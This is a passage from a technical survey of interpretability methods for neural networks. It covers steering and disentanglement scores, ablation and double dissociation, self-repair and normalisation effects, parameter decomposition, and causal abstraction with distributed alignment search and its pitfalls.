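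Suppose an analyst has found a feature that may represent a city's continent. While the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", they replace the feature's value with the one it takes in a sentence about Tokyo. If the model outputs "Asia", the feature controls the continent the model outputs. They then make the same replacement while the model processes "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French" rather than "Japanese", the replacement has not changed the language.

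The *Cause* score is the share of prompts about the target fact for which the answer changes as intended. The *Iso* score is the share of prompts about other facts for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those facts. The final score, *Disentangle*, is

½ (Cause + Iso).

A feature that never changes an answer scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, for an average of 0.5. Replacing all of the model's information about Paris with its information about Tokyo scores about 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, which also averages about 0.5. Only an average well above 0.5 therefore indicates selectivity, and the two separate scores are more informative than their average.

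A perfect score may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so if the model infers the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan will also change its continent to Asia. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some facts may be inseparable inside the model, and they think failures to separate them can show how it organises knowledge.

In Llama2-7B, the best method was their own. It uses labelled examples to find a subspace where intervening changes the target fact and preserves the others, so it is trained directly for selectivity, unlike the SAEs that Mueller and colleagues tested.

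RAVEL is more lenient than Mueller and colleagues' scores in that it checks only the model's answer. If the log-odds of "French" against "Japanese" fall from 6 to 1, the answer stays the same and Iso doesn't register the change. In their scores, this would be a side effect of 5. RAVEL's interventions are also milder, because they use values that the feature takes on other inputs. Neither Cause nor Iso tests additivity, because each intervention changes a single feature or subspace.

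### The same feature in different texts

A feature can also interact with the text around it. If their effects on the output were additive, steering the feature would have the same effect in every text. Duan tested this for 300 SAE features in each of four models. He added one unit of a feature's direction at the last token of various texts and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. *Stability* is the average absolute value of the cosine between the change in each text and the mean change. He also counted how many SAE features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

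The main aim was to predict both measures before steering, from properties such as how closely a feature's direction resembles the other directions in the dictionary. Duan ranked new features by how cleanly he expected them to steer, then tested the top and bottom groups on new texts.

| Model | Layers after the steered one | Stability, top / bottom group | Side effects per unit of effect, top / bottom group |
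|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The predictions clearly improved stability in the two smaller models and reduced side effects in GPT-2 and Llama. In Gemma, they reduced side effects slightly but did not improve stability. The best predictor of side effects varied by model. In GPT-2, features with many close neighbours in the dictionary had more side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama, the best predictor was the size of a feature's direct effect on the output. Reducing overlap between directions may therefore help more in some models than in others. Each group contained only 25 to 32 features, and Duan used a single steering strength apart from a small check in GPT-2.

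Stability is high when only one layer remains and low when more than a dozen do. We would expect this if the text could change a feature's effect at each later layer. But the models also differ in size and type of SAE, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked how often a feature's effect has a fixed direction. They studied three types of SAE at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and used the RAVEL cities to select features that help change the model's answer about a city's country. They then removed each feature in up to 64 texts where it was active and compared the resulting changes in the scores of possible next words.

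| | ReLU | Top-K | Matryoshka Batch Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Some other low-dimensional pattern | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 features, or about 0.2%, changed the output in one consistent direction. Most of the others showed no clear pattern. These proportions depend on the thresholds for each category, and the method selected the features for their joint effect, so some may do little individually. Even so, consistent effects seem rare among these features.

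This does not contradict the near-perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found. They compared separate and joint steering on the same sentences, so they would not have detected a feature whose effect varied between sentences. Their probes also reduced each result to a score for one concept. A science feature might make "enzyme" more likely in one text and "telescope" more likely in another, but both changes could raise the probe's score for science by the same amount.

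Hoang and colleagues found even less consistency among features that take part in operations on the prompt, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. Only three of 239 had a fixed direction. This makes sense for copying, since the same operation should raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The effect depends on both the operation and the word, much as the output in case 3 depended on the product of A and B. The model still depended heavily on these features. In one task, it had to find trigger words in a prompt and give their assigned label. Removing nine Top-K features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine randomly chosen features that were similarly active left it at about 94% on average.

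## Ablation tests and compensation by later components

Hoang and colleagues' experiment showed that the task depended on the nine features they removed, but not that the features serve only that task, because damage to an important part of a network can make it worse at many things. To find out whether two functions rely on separate parts, a researcher has to remove each part in turn and test both functions each time.

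### Double dissociation

In a *double dissociation*, removing part A impairs function A and spares function B, and removing part B does the reverse. Neuroscientists treat this as the strongest evidence that two functions are separate, but Saha and colleagues point out that researchers often measure only whether a neuron or brain region responds more to one function than to the other, which is weaker evidence. A response shows only that a part carries information. In case 1 of the worked example, the direction v predicted tense but didn't affect the output for tense.

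A single dissociation, where damage stops function A but spares function B, doesn't show that the two are separate. Both could depend on one resource, with A needing 80% of it and B needing 40%, so that losing 30% would stop only A. No loss of that resource could stop B and spare A, so also finding the reverse pattern rules this explanation out.

Saha and colleagues turn the idea into a score, the *double dissociation index* (DDI):

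DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 ).

The selective drop Δˢᵉˡ is the fall in accuracy on the function that an ablation should impair, and the collateral drop Δᶜᵒˡ is the fall on the function that it should spare. The index compares the smaller selective drop with the larger collateral drop, so a good result from one ablation can't offset a poor result from another.

One of their tests used ten recurrent networks, each with 256 neurons. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, plus a signal indicating which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies after setting different subspaces to zero:

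| Subspace removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Saha and colleagues describe the index as approaching 1 for a perfect dissociation. But guessing is right half the time on this task, so accuracy drops by only about 0.37 when a network loses a function completely. The separation is therefore stronger than it looks when 0.278 is compared with 1.

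The last row of the table shows that two functions can be doubly dissociated without being self-contained. Removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 percentage points, so both functions also depend on something they share.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Whether a network passes can depend on which parts the researcher is allowed to remove. Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity, each more permissive than the last:

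- **Unit-level:** the two functions use separate sets of neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** some rotation of the activation space puts the two functions in separate subspaces at right angles.
- **Linear:** some invertible linear map separates them, even if the subspaces are not at right angles.

At the linear level, they limit the map's *condition number*, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1. In case 2 of the worked example, where the directions are 60 degrees apart, no rotation gives A and B an axis each, but a linear map that reads along w and its counterpart does, with a condition number of only 1.7. Setting A's coordinate to zero then leaves B's contribution to its own output at 1, whereas ablating everything along u cut it to 0.75.

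The researchers fit a map by training it together with two linear readouts, so that each subspace contains enough information to perform its own task. They then run the network on new trials and set one subspace to zero at every time step.

The main test used networks that had learned eleven tasks. In one task ("Anti"), the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another ("DM1"), it reports the stronger of two stimuli. These two tasks have no computation in common. Some of the networks used softplus neurons, whose activity is always positive, and others used tanh neurons, whose activity lies between −1 and 1.

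| Level | DDI, softplus networks | DDI, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, no division of the neurons into groups separated the tasks well, and a more thorough search raised the index only to 0.08. A rotation separates the tasks fairly well, but a researcher who tested only groups of neurons would have concluded that they were inseparable.

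In the softplus networks, where activity cannot be negative, 74% of neurons varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. This difference fits Dorrell and colleagues' theory, in which that constraint makes separate neurons worthwhile.

In the softplus networks, the score fell from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with invertible linear maps. Every rotation is an invertible linear map, so the best such map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The fall must therefore be due to the search missing the best map, and low scores elsewhere could also be due to failed searches.

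### Whether the fitting creates the separation

A flexible map might separate any two things a researcher asks for, so Saha and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In the motion and colour networks, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers.

Those two controls are fairly easy to pass, because a map with no real target to fit is unlikely to find anything the network uses. Pairs of tasks that share a computation are a harder test. The researchers paired DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, and with one that adds stimuli for the network to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in either kind of network. The fit had real targets for both tasks and still could not separate them, which is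 good evidence that it does not find dissociations where none exist.

The motion and colour networks also show how badly a probe can mislead. One direction fitted by regression accounted for 77% of the variance in the motion evidence, and another, almost at right angles to it, accounted for 76% of the variance in the colour evidence. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The subspaces that did affect accuracy had about 15 dimensions.

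This affects how much weight to give the results for vision and language models. The study's abstract states that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate under ablation in these models. The experiments behind that statement use nearest-neighbour retrieval, which tests whether inputs that share a property lie close together in the subspace meant for it. None of them involves removing a subspace and checking what the model can still do.

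For images, the researchers rendered each of 100 photographs in 100 painting styles and found every image's 99 nearest neighbours. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, images with the same style made up 16.1 times as large a share of the neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace. For images with the same content, the share was 5.3 times as large in the content subspace as in the style subspace. With a rotation, the ratios fell to 7.2 and 2.6, and with groups of neurons they were close to 1, meaning no separation. Shuffling the labels also brought them close to 1. In ResNets, an older family of image models, style hardly separated under any map.

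Saha and colleagues compared how often each subspace retrieved a sentence with the same grammar or a paraphrase. In Pythia-410M, the syntactic subspace's relative advantage for grammar was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the other subspace never succeeded. The semantic subspace's advantage for paraphrases was 0.66. Groups of neurons had smaller advantages, 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for paraphrases.

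These are real differences in where the information lies, and they held on images and sentences not used in the fit. But they are the same kind of evidence as the earlier result for the motion direction, which predicted well but had no effect. Saha and colleagues say the missing experiment is to remove the content subspace and check whether the model stops recognising objects while still judging texture correctly.

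### Agreement near decision boundaries

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, test whether smaller parts can jointly replace a whole classifier. They build one component for each class by copying the network and removing some of its neurons. The class whose component gives the highest score becomes the prediction. The network is *decompositional* if the result meets three conditions:

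P(the two predictions differ | input near a decision boundary) ≤ ε,

|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ for every two components,

|Sₖ| / |S| ≤ 1 − η for every component.

Here Sₖ is the set of neurons that component k keeps, and S is the full set. The first condition requires agreement with the original network, the second limits how much the components overlap, and the third makes each component smaller than the original.

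A *decision boundary* is where a small change to the input changes the predicted class. Testing near it matters because agreement on easy inputs obscures disagreement on hard ones. If two classifiers differ on 20% of the hardest fifth of inputs and nowhere else, they agree on 96% of all inputs. The boundary is hard to locate, so Lee and colleagues use the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. They set ε = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.3.

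| BERT-small on | Classes | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Neurons removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 5.2% | 0.36 | 50% | passes |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 21.3% | 0.40 | 50% | fails |

Two vision models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Lee and colleagues report only whether these models passed or failed, so the results can't be compared numerically with those for language models. The components agreed with the original only when they were nearly identical to one another.

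Lee and colleagues conclude that decompositionality depends on the architecture and that language transformers have it while vision models do not. The evidence for this is thin. The same kind of language model passed on one text task and failed on the other, and two vision models failed on a single dataset. So the task clearly matters, and comparing text with images changes the task along with the architecture.

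The overlap condition is also weaker than its threshold of 0.5 suggests, because it allows two components to share 67% of their neurons. The largest overlap in the successful case was 0.36, which means those two components share 53% of their neurons. Two random halves of a network have an expected overlap of about one third by the same measure. The condition does exclude the trivial answer of using practically the same network for every class. A standard pruning method, Wanda, disagreed with the original on only 1.0% of the hard inputs, but its overlap was 0.99.

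This criterion tests whether a component is *sufficient* for its class, whereas a double dissociation tests whether a part is *necessary* for its function. A network with two complete copies of the same machinery could pass the first test and fail the second, because removing either copy would change nothing.

### Removing unimportant weights in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a criterion that deals with such copies better. Their method, SPD, splits a network's weights rather than its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

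W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where each piece reads the activation vector along one direction, V_c, and writes its result along another, U_c. For every input, a second network estimates each piece's *causal importance* g_c, between 0 and 1. The method then weakens the pieces by multiplying them by masks,

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1.

A piece with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can be set to any strength from zero to full. The output should stay almost the same for every permitted choice of masks. Training also favours low importance values, so that each input needs as few pieces as possible.

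The requirement covers every combination because simpler tests miss some kinds of dependence. This table gives the change in the score of the correct answer for three invented pairs of parts.

| Pair | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Backups for each other | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Opposite contributions | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Removing parts one at a time makes backups look unimportant, because another part compensates for each one removed. If two parts make opposite contributions, removing both together hides their importance, because their effects cancel. The any-combination rule treats a set of parts as unimportant only if removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. Under this rule, both parts of the cancelling pair count as important, and so does at least one of the backups.

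Since training favours having few important pieces, it tends to mark only one of two pieces that can back each other up as important, and the choice between them may be arbitrary. An importance of 0 therefore means only that the network can manage without a piece as long as the important ones are in place, and the piece may still be able to do the job.

Nobody can test every combination of pieces, especially since pieces can be partially removed, so SPD tries random masks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that SPD is less sensitive to its settings than its predecessor and can handle slightly larger models, but the test cases were still small.

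*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It replaced some of the random masks with adversarial ones, which an optimiser adjusts to do as much damage as possible while leaving the important pieces alone. About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and on average 205 of them, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at any one position in a text.

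| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Share of training that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it predicted text equally well. By this measure, discarding the unimportant pieces makes the model considerably worse, even though the prediction error rises by only 0.23.

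Adversarial masks did far more damage than random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero if nothing changes. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. So the any-combination rule holds roughly for random combinations but fails for adversarial ones.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that each of 9,800 unimportant pieces shifts a score by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing a random half usually changes the score by less than 0.1, because the effects mostly cancel. Removing only those that raise the score lowers it by 4.9. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, which seems reasonable if failure takes thousands of coordinated removals. But they have no principled way to choose the number of steps at which a decomposition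 should fail, so the criterion is still partly a matter of judgement.

Decomposing a whole model also takes a lot of compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce this by looking only for the components that process chosen inputs, such as a single prompt or code in one programming language. One large component handles everything else.

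### Self-repair

Trained language models can develop backups like those in the table without anyone designing them. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, which later components read and the final layer converts into scores. A component therefore affects the model's output directly, through what it adds, and indirectly, through later components that respond to the total.

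Suppose one component adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct word. When a researcher removes it, later components add 2 more than before, so the log-odds fall by only 1. The component's *direct effect* is 3 and its *total effect* is 1. The difference of 2 is called *self-repair*.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it was recalling facts. Later attention layers often compensated for part of the removed layers' effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after the removal. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and might be expected to produce such compensation.

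In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) then removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes it overshot, leaving the correct word with a higher score than before the removal. Part of the repair came from small sets of neurons that normally erase some of a head's contribution and had less to erase once the head was removed.

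That mechanism helps explain self-repair. A neuron that lowers any score that gets too high will respond to an ablation even if it has no special function as a backup. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this in their decomposition by distinguishing a piece's activity from its causal importance, because a piece can act strongly in its own layer while later components suppress its effect.

Self-repair can hide a real double dissociation or produce a misleading one. If other parts compensate for the removed one, the function that depends on it is impaired less, and two separate functions can look inseparable. Self-repair can also hide a part's role in a second function. Suppose functions A and B both use a part in the intact network, but only B has a backup. Removing the part impairs A and spares B, which looks like evidence that B never used it. For a full double dissociation to arise this way,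 removing a second part would have to impair B and spare A, which is less likely but possible.

### Normalisation

Transformers also adjust to an ablation without any learned response. Normalisation steps divide the running total by its length, so removing one contribution changes that length and rescales the remaining contributions.

In the worked example with orthogonal directions, h = u + v when both variables are on. Dividing h by its length, √2, gives a reading of 0.71 along v. Ablating A leaves only v, and the reading rises to 1. B's reading has increased by 41%, even though the two directions are at right angles and no later component has responded.

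If the removed part is orthogonal to the rest and makes up a fraction f of the total's squared length, normalisation multiplies the rest by 1/√(1 − f). The rest grows by 0.5% if f is 1%, and by 20% if f is 30%. For most single components in a large model, f is probably closer to 1%, but the effect is too large to ignore when a researcher removes a whole layer or a large subspace.

Rescaling can even reverse the apparent sign of a contribution. Suppose that a head adds (1, 3) to the total, everything else adds (3, 1), and the first entry determines the score of the correct word. Before the ablation, the normalised first entry is 4/√32, or 0.71. Removing the head raises it to 3/√10, or 0.95, so the score goes up even though the head supplied a quarter of the original first entry. If the researcher keeps the original divisor, the entry falls to 3/√32, or 0.53, which correctly shows that the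 head's contribution was positive.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that changes in the final normalisation step could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. This problem would affect Saha and colleagues' experiment if it were run in a transformer, but it does not affect their dissociation scores because their recurrent networks have no final normalisation step.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation, the source of the problem, by further training GPT-2 models until they worked without it. The largest model's prediction error rose by only about 0.03. In the altered models, each component's contribution to a score exactly equals its direct effect. But these models differ slightly from the originals, and their later components can still compensate in other ways.

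### Better test designs

The most direct remedy is to run each ablation twice. In the first run, the researcher holds all later components and the normalisation divisor at their original values, which gives the direct effect. In the second, the researcher lets everything after the ablation change in response, which gives the total effect. A large gap between the two reveals compensation. Which effect to use depends on the question. Predicting whether removing a part will disable an ability requires the total effect, but the direct effect is better for explaining how the intact network produced its answer, because it measures what the part contributed before anything adjusted.

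Removing groups of parts exposes backups that single removals miss, as in the second row of the table of pairs. There may be too many pairs to test them all, so it helps to have a list of likely backups, such as the later components whose output changed most in the free run. An adversarial search like the one Bushnaq and colleagues use can look for damaging combinations without listing them all, but it may also find combinations that never matter on ordinary inputs.

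In a recurrent network, later time steps act as the later components and can write the missing information back into the subspace. Saha and colleagues prevent this by setting the subspace to zero at every step. Removing a subspace at one layer of a transformer does not prevent the information from being recovered, because any later layer can recompute it from what is left.

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the removed part. If a component's output always lies between 9 and 11 and averages 10, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it never enters in normal use, and the resulting errors may have little to do with the information the component carried. Replacing the output with its average removes the variation and keeps the constant part. Using the component's output on another input has one advantage over the average, which is that the component really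 produces that value.

Averages over many prompts can hide both failures and compensation by later components. If an ablation lowers a score by 2 on half the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half, the mean effect is zero. Reporting the spread across prompts, alongside the effect of removing a random subspace of the same size, takes little extra work and reveals such cancellation.

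## Causal abstraction: replacing a part with a simpler variable

Ablation can show that a network depends on a part, but not what the part represents. To test a hypothesis about what it represents, an analyst can give the part the value it takes on another input, and check whether the network's output matches what the hypothesis predicts. *Causal abstraction* builds on this idea to define when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a common foundation for interpretability methods, including ablation, steering and SAEs.

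### An algorithm, a network and a map between them

Causal abstraction compares two causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. The low-level model is the network, with one variable per neuron. The high-level model is the algorithm, with a few variables that a person can understand.

An *alignment* assigns each high-level variable a group of neurons, and no neuron may belong to two groups. It also gives each group a function that converts the neurons' activity into a value of the variable. The analyst ignores any leftover neurons.

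Write τ for the map that translates a whole network state into a state of the algorithm, and ω(i) for the algorithm's version of an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention that the alignment can translate. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

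Any alignment breaks down into three steps, which are ignoring some neurons, merging others into a single variable, and merging some of that variable's values. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the steps with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute

max(x₁ − x₂, 0), max(x₂ − x₁, 0) and x₁ + x₂,

and the output is half their total. They ignore the third neuron, merge the first two, and reduce the merged values to one bit that is 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The algorithm then outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0.

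This algorithm gives the right answer for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails the condition above. Suppose we run the network on (1, 2) but set the first two neurons to 3 and 0, their values on (5, 2). The third neuron is still 3, so the output is ½(3 + 0 + 3) = 3. The corresponding change in the algorithm is to set the bit to 1, which gives an output of 1. The network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the bit leaves out, and only an intervention reveals this.

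### Swapping a value in a three-digit sum

In an *interchange intervention*, the analyst runs the network on a *base* input but sets one part to the activity it has on a *source* input. Huang and colleagues made this kind of swap between Paris and Tokyo.

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and an analyst suspects that a group of neurons stores S = a + b and that later layers add c. The network normally outputs 6 for the base input 1, 2, 3 and 20 for the source input 4, 7, 9. To test the hypothesis, the analyst runs the network on the base input but replaces those neurons' activations with the ones from the source input. If the hypothesis is right, this changes S from 3 to 11 and leaves c at 3, so the output should be 14. Other hypotheses predict different outputs, such as 9 if the neurons store only a.

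| What the neurons supply to later layers | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 11 |
| a + b | 14 |
| b + c | 17 |
| a + b + c | 20 |

The choice of inputs matters. With 4, 7, 6 as the source, neurons that store a + b and neurons that store b + c would both give 14.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It needs a baseline because swapping neurons that have no effect still produces some matches. With random digits, such neurons score 6.7%, which is how often the source and the base have the same S. On a task with two equally common answers, the baseline is usually near 50%.

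Geiger and colleagues also hand-built a small network so that they could check its alignment completely. It receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One group of four neurons represents whether the first pair matches, and another group represents whether the second pair does. Each test runs the network on one input and replaces the two groups' values with values from two other runs, one for each group. With 81 possible inputs, there are 81³ = 531,441 cases, and the condition held in all of them. For a language model, an analyst can test only a sample of cases.

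### Where separability enters

The non-overlapping assignment is one place where the theory requires separability. If the neurons for S also supplied c, the swap would also copy the source's value of c, which is 9, and the output would be 20.

The other is that setting one variable must leave the rest unchanged and take full effect. Suppose the network stores a + b in two places and later layers average the copies. Swapping one copy gives (3 + 11)/2 + 3 = 10, which matches neither the original total nor the predicted one. The analyst would have to put both copies in the same group.

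Geiger and colleagues express this requirement as two rules. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must erase the first. They use the term *modular features* for variables that obey both rules and can be reached from the neurons by an invertible map.

Case 2 of the worked example, with directions 60 degrees apart, shows how overlap can break the first rule. Suppose the activation vector starts at zero. If the analyst sets the reading along u to 1 by moving along u, then sets the reading along v to 0 by moving along v, the reading along u ends at 0.75. In the opposite order, it ends at 1. The order doesn't matter if the analyst instead sets the strengths of A and B, which are read along w and its counterpart rather than along u and v.

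Case 3, where the output is the product AB, obeys both rules. An algorithm that multiplies A by B predicts the result of every swap, so it is a correct abstraction even though the two effects don't add. Causal abstraction therefore allows variables to interact if the algorithm includes the interaction. An analyst can identify A and B separately but can't predict the effect of changing one of them without the algorithm.

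### Learning a rotation

In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, a rotation separated two tasks that no division of the neurons could. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns such a rotation. The analyst first chooses how many dimensions each variable gets. DAS then replaces the part of the base activation vector that lies in a variable's subspace:

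h_new = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where the columns of P are orthogonal directions of length one that span the subspace. The later layers run on h_new, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until their output agrees with the algorithm's as often as possible. The subspaces are orthogonal, so replacing one variable's coordinates leaves the coordinates of the others alone. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed the need to search by hand for the right number of dimensions by learning that too.

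The original DAS experiments found perfect alignments for two yes/no variables: whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. But the subspace for entailment could be split into smaller ones that represented the identities of the two words. Swapping both identities also swaps the relation, so the perfect score for entailment did not mean the network had computed the relation at that point. The subspace for equality could not be split this way.

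### Dormant pathways

The search favors any subspace that produces the right output, even if the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can create an illusion. The search can find a direction that combines one that differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output with a *dormant* one that could affect the output but normally stays the same. Replacing the base input's value along the combined direction with the source input's value then uses the difference in the first direction to change the dormant one, which changes the output.

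A network with three hidden neurons can show the problem. For an input x, the neurons have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on the first neuron, and the second is always zero, so the third neuron alone appears to determine the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping in the source's component along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the activation vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been changed to 5, although the third neuron is still 1.

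Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model on *indirect object identification*. In this task, a text introduces two people, one of them gives something to someone, and the model has to name the other person. Using DAS, they found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, but earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They found a similar illusion in factual recall.

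Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in feed-forward layers, because many directions in these layers have no effect on later layers. In GPT-2 small, for example, a feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues still accept some subspace swaps. In the *residual stream*, the running total that connects a transformer's layers, they found a direction for the same position information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

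Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), they argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than from a basic flaw in the method, and that the illusions depend on the definition of causality. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, so the dispute isn't simply between the method's supporters and its critics.

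The three-neuron network shows why the definition matters. Swapping everything except the combined direction leaves the output at 1, and so does swapping everything except the third neuron. By these tests, each direction is sufficient and necessary for the change. Swapping the first two neurons together has no effect, which distinguishes the two directions. But this counts against the combined direction only if the analyst has a reason to treat those two neurons as a unit, for example because they belong to the same layer.

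The first two neurons can also be described as containing two directions that both affect the output and normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. They seem right about what training produces, although a swap cannot confirm it.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

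Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a comparison that doesn't require settling this dispute. They copy the entire activation vector at the same place from the source to the base, which requires no training, and compare the effect with that of copying only the learned subspace. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the median score for copying the whole vector.

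They prove that, for small changes in the activation vector, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposite effect. In the three-neuron network, the combined direction raises the output by 4 and the rest of the first two neurons lowers it by 4, so the total effect is zero.

The excess comes largely from how DAS is trained. Its usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as confidence in the target answer rises, even after the swap has had as much effect as changing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation vector before the output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the input. On movie reviews, swapping along a direction learned with cross-entropy moved the log-odds 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as changing the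 input did in six small models. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, the swap's effect stayed close to that target across fourteen models.

IIA often fails to reveal the excess because it depends only on which answer scores highest. An effect of the right size doesn't rule out a dormant pathway either, since the combined direction in the three-neuron network has exactly the right effect. An analyst who suspects a dormant pathway should compare the direction with the whole component that contains it.

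### Any algorithm fits with a flexible enough map

A rotation is a fairly restricted map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Geiger and colleagues deliberately allow any invertible map, because a network might encode some variables in ways that no rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues show that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. They prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

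1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

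The result covers swaps between values that the network produces on real inputs, including inputs processed under earlier swaps. Researchers normally test this version of the definition.

The three-digit sum shows how a map can do this. There are 1,000 possible inputs, and each has its own activation vector. An invertible map can relabel each vector with two values, the sum S and a code identifying the input. S has 19 possible values, so there are 19,000 combinations of sum and code, but only 1,000 occur naturally. The map can be built to translate each of the other 18,000 into any unused activation vector. For example, when a swap combines S = 11 with the code for 1, 2, 3, the map can produce a vector that makes the later layers output 14. The swap gives the right output even if the network never computed S, because the addition is built into the map. The same method works for b + c, or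 for any other variable in an algorithm that gets the sums right.

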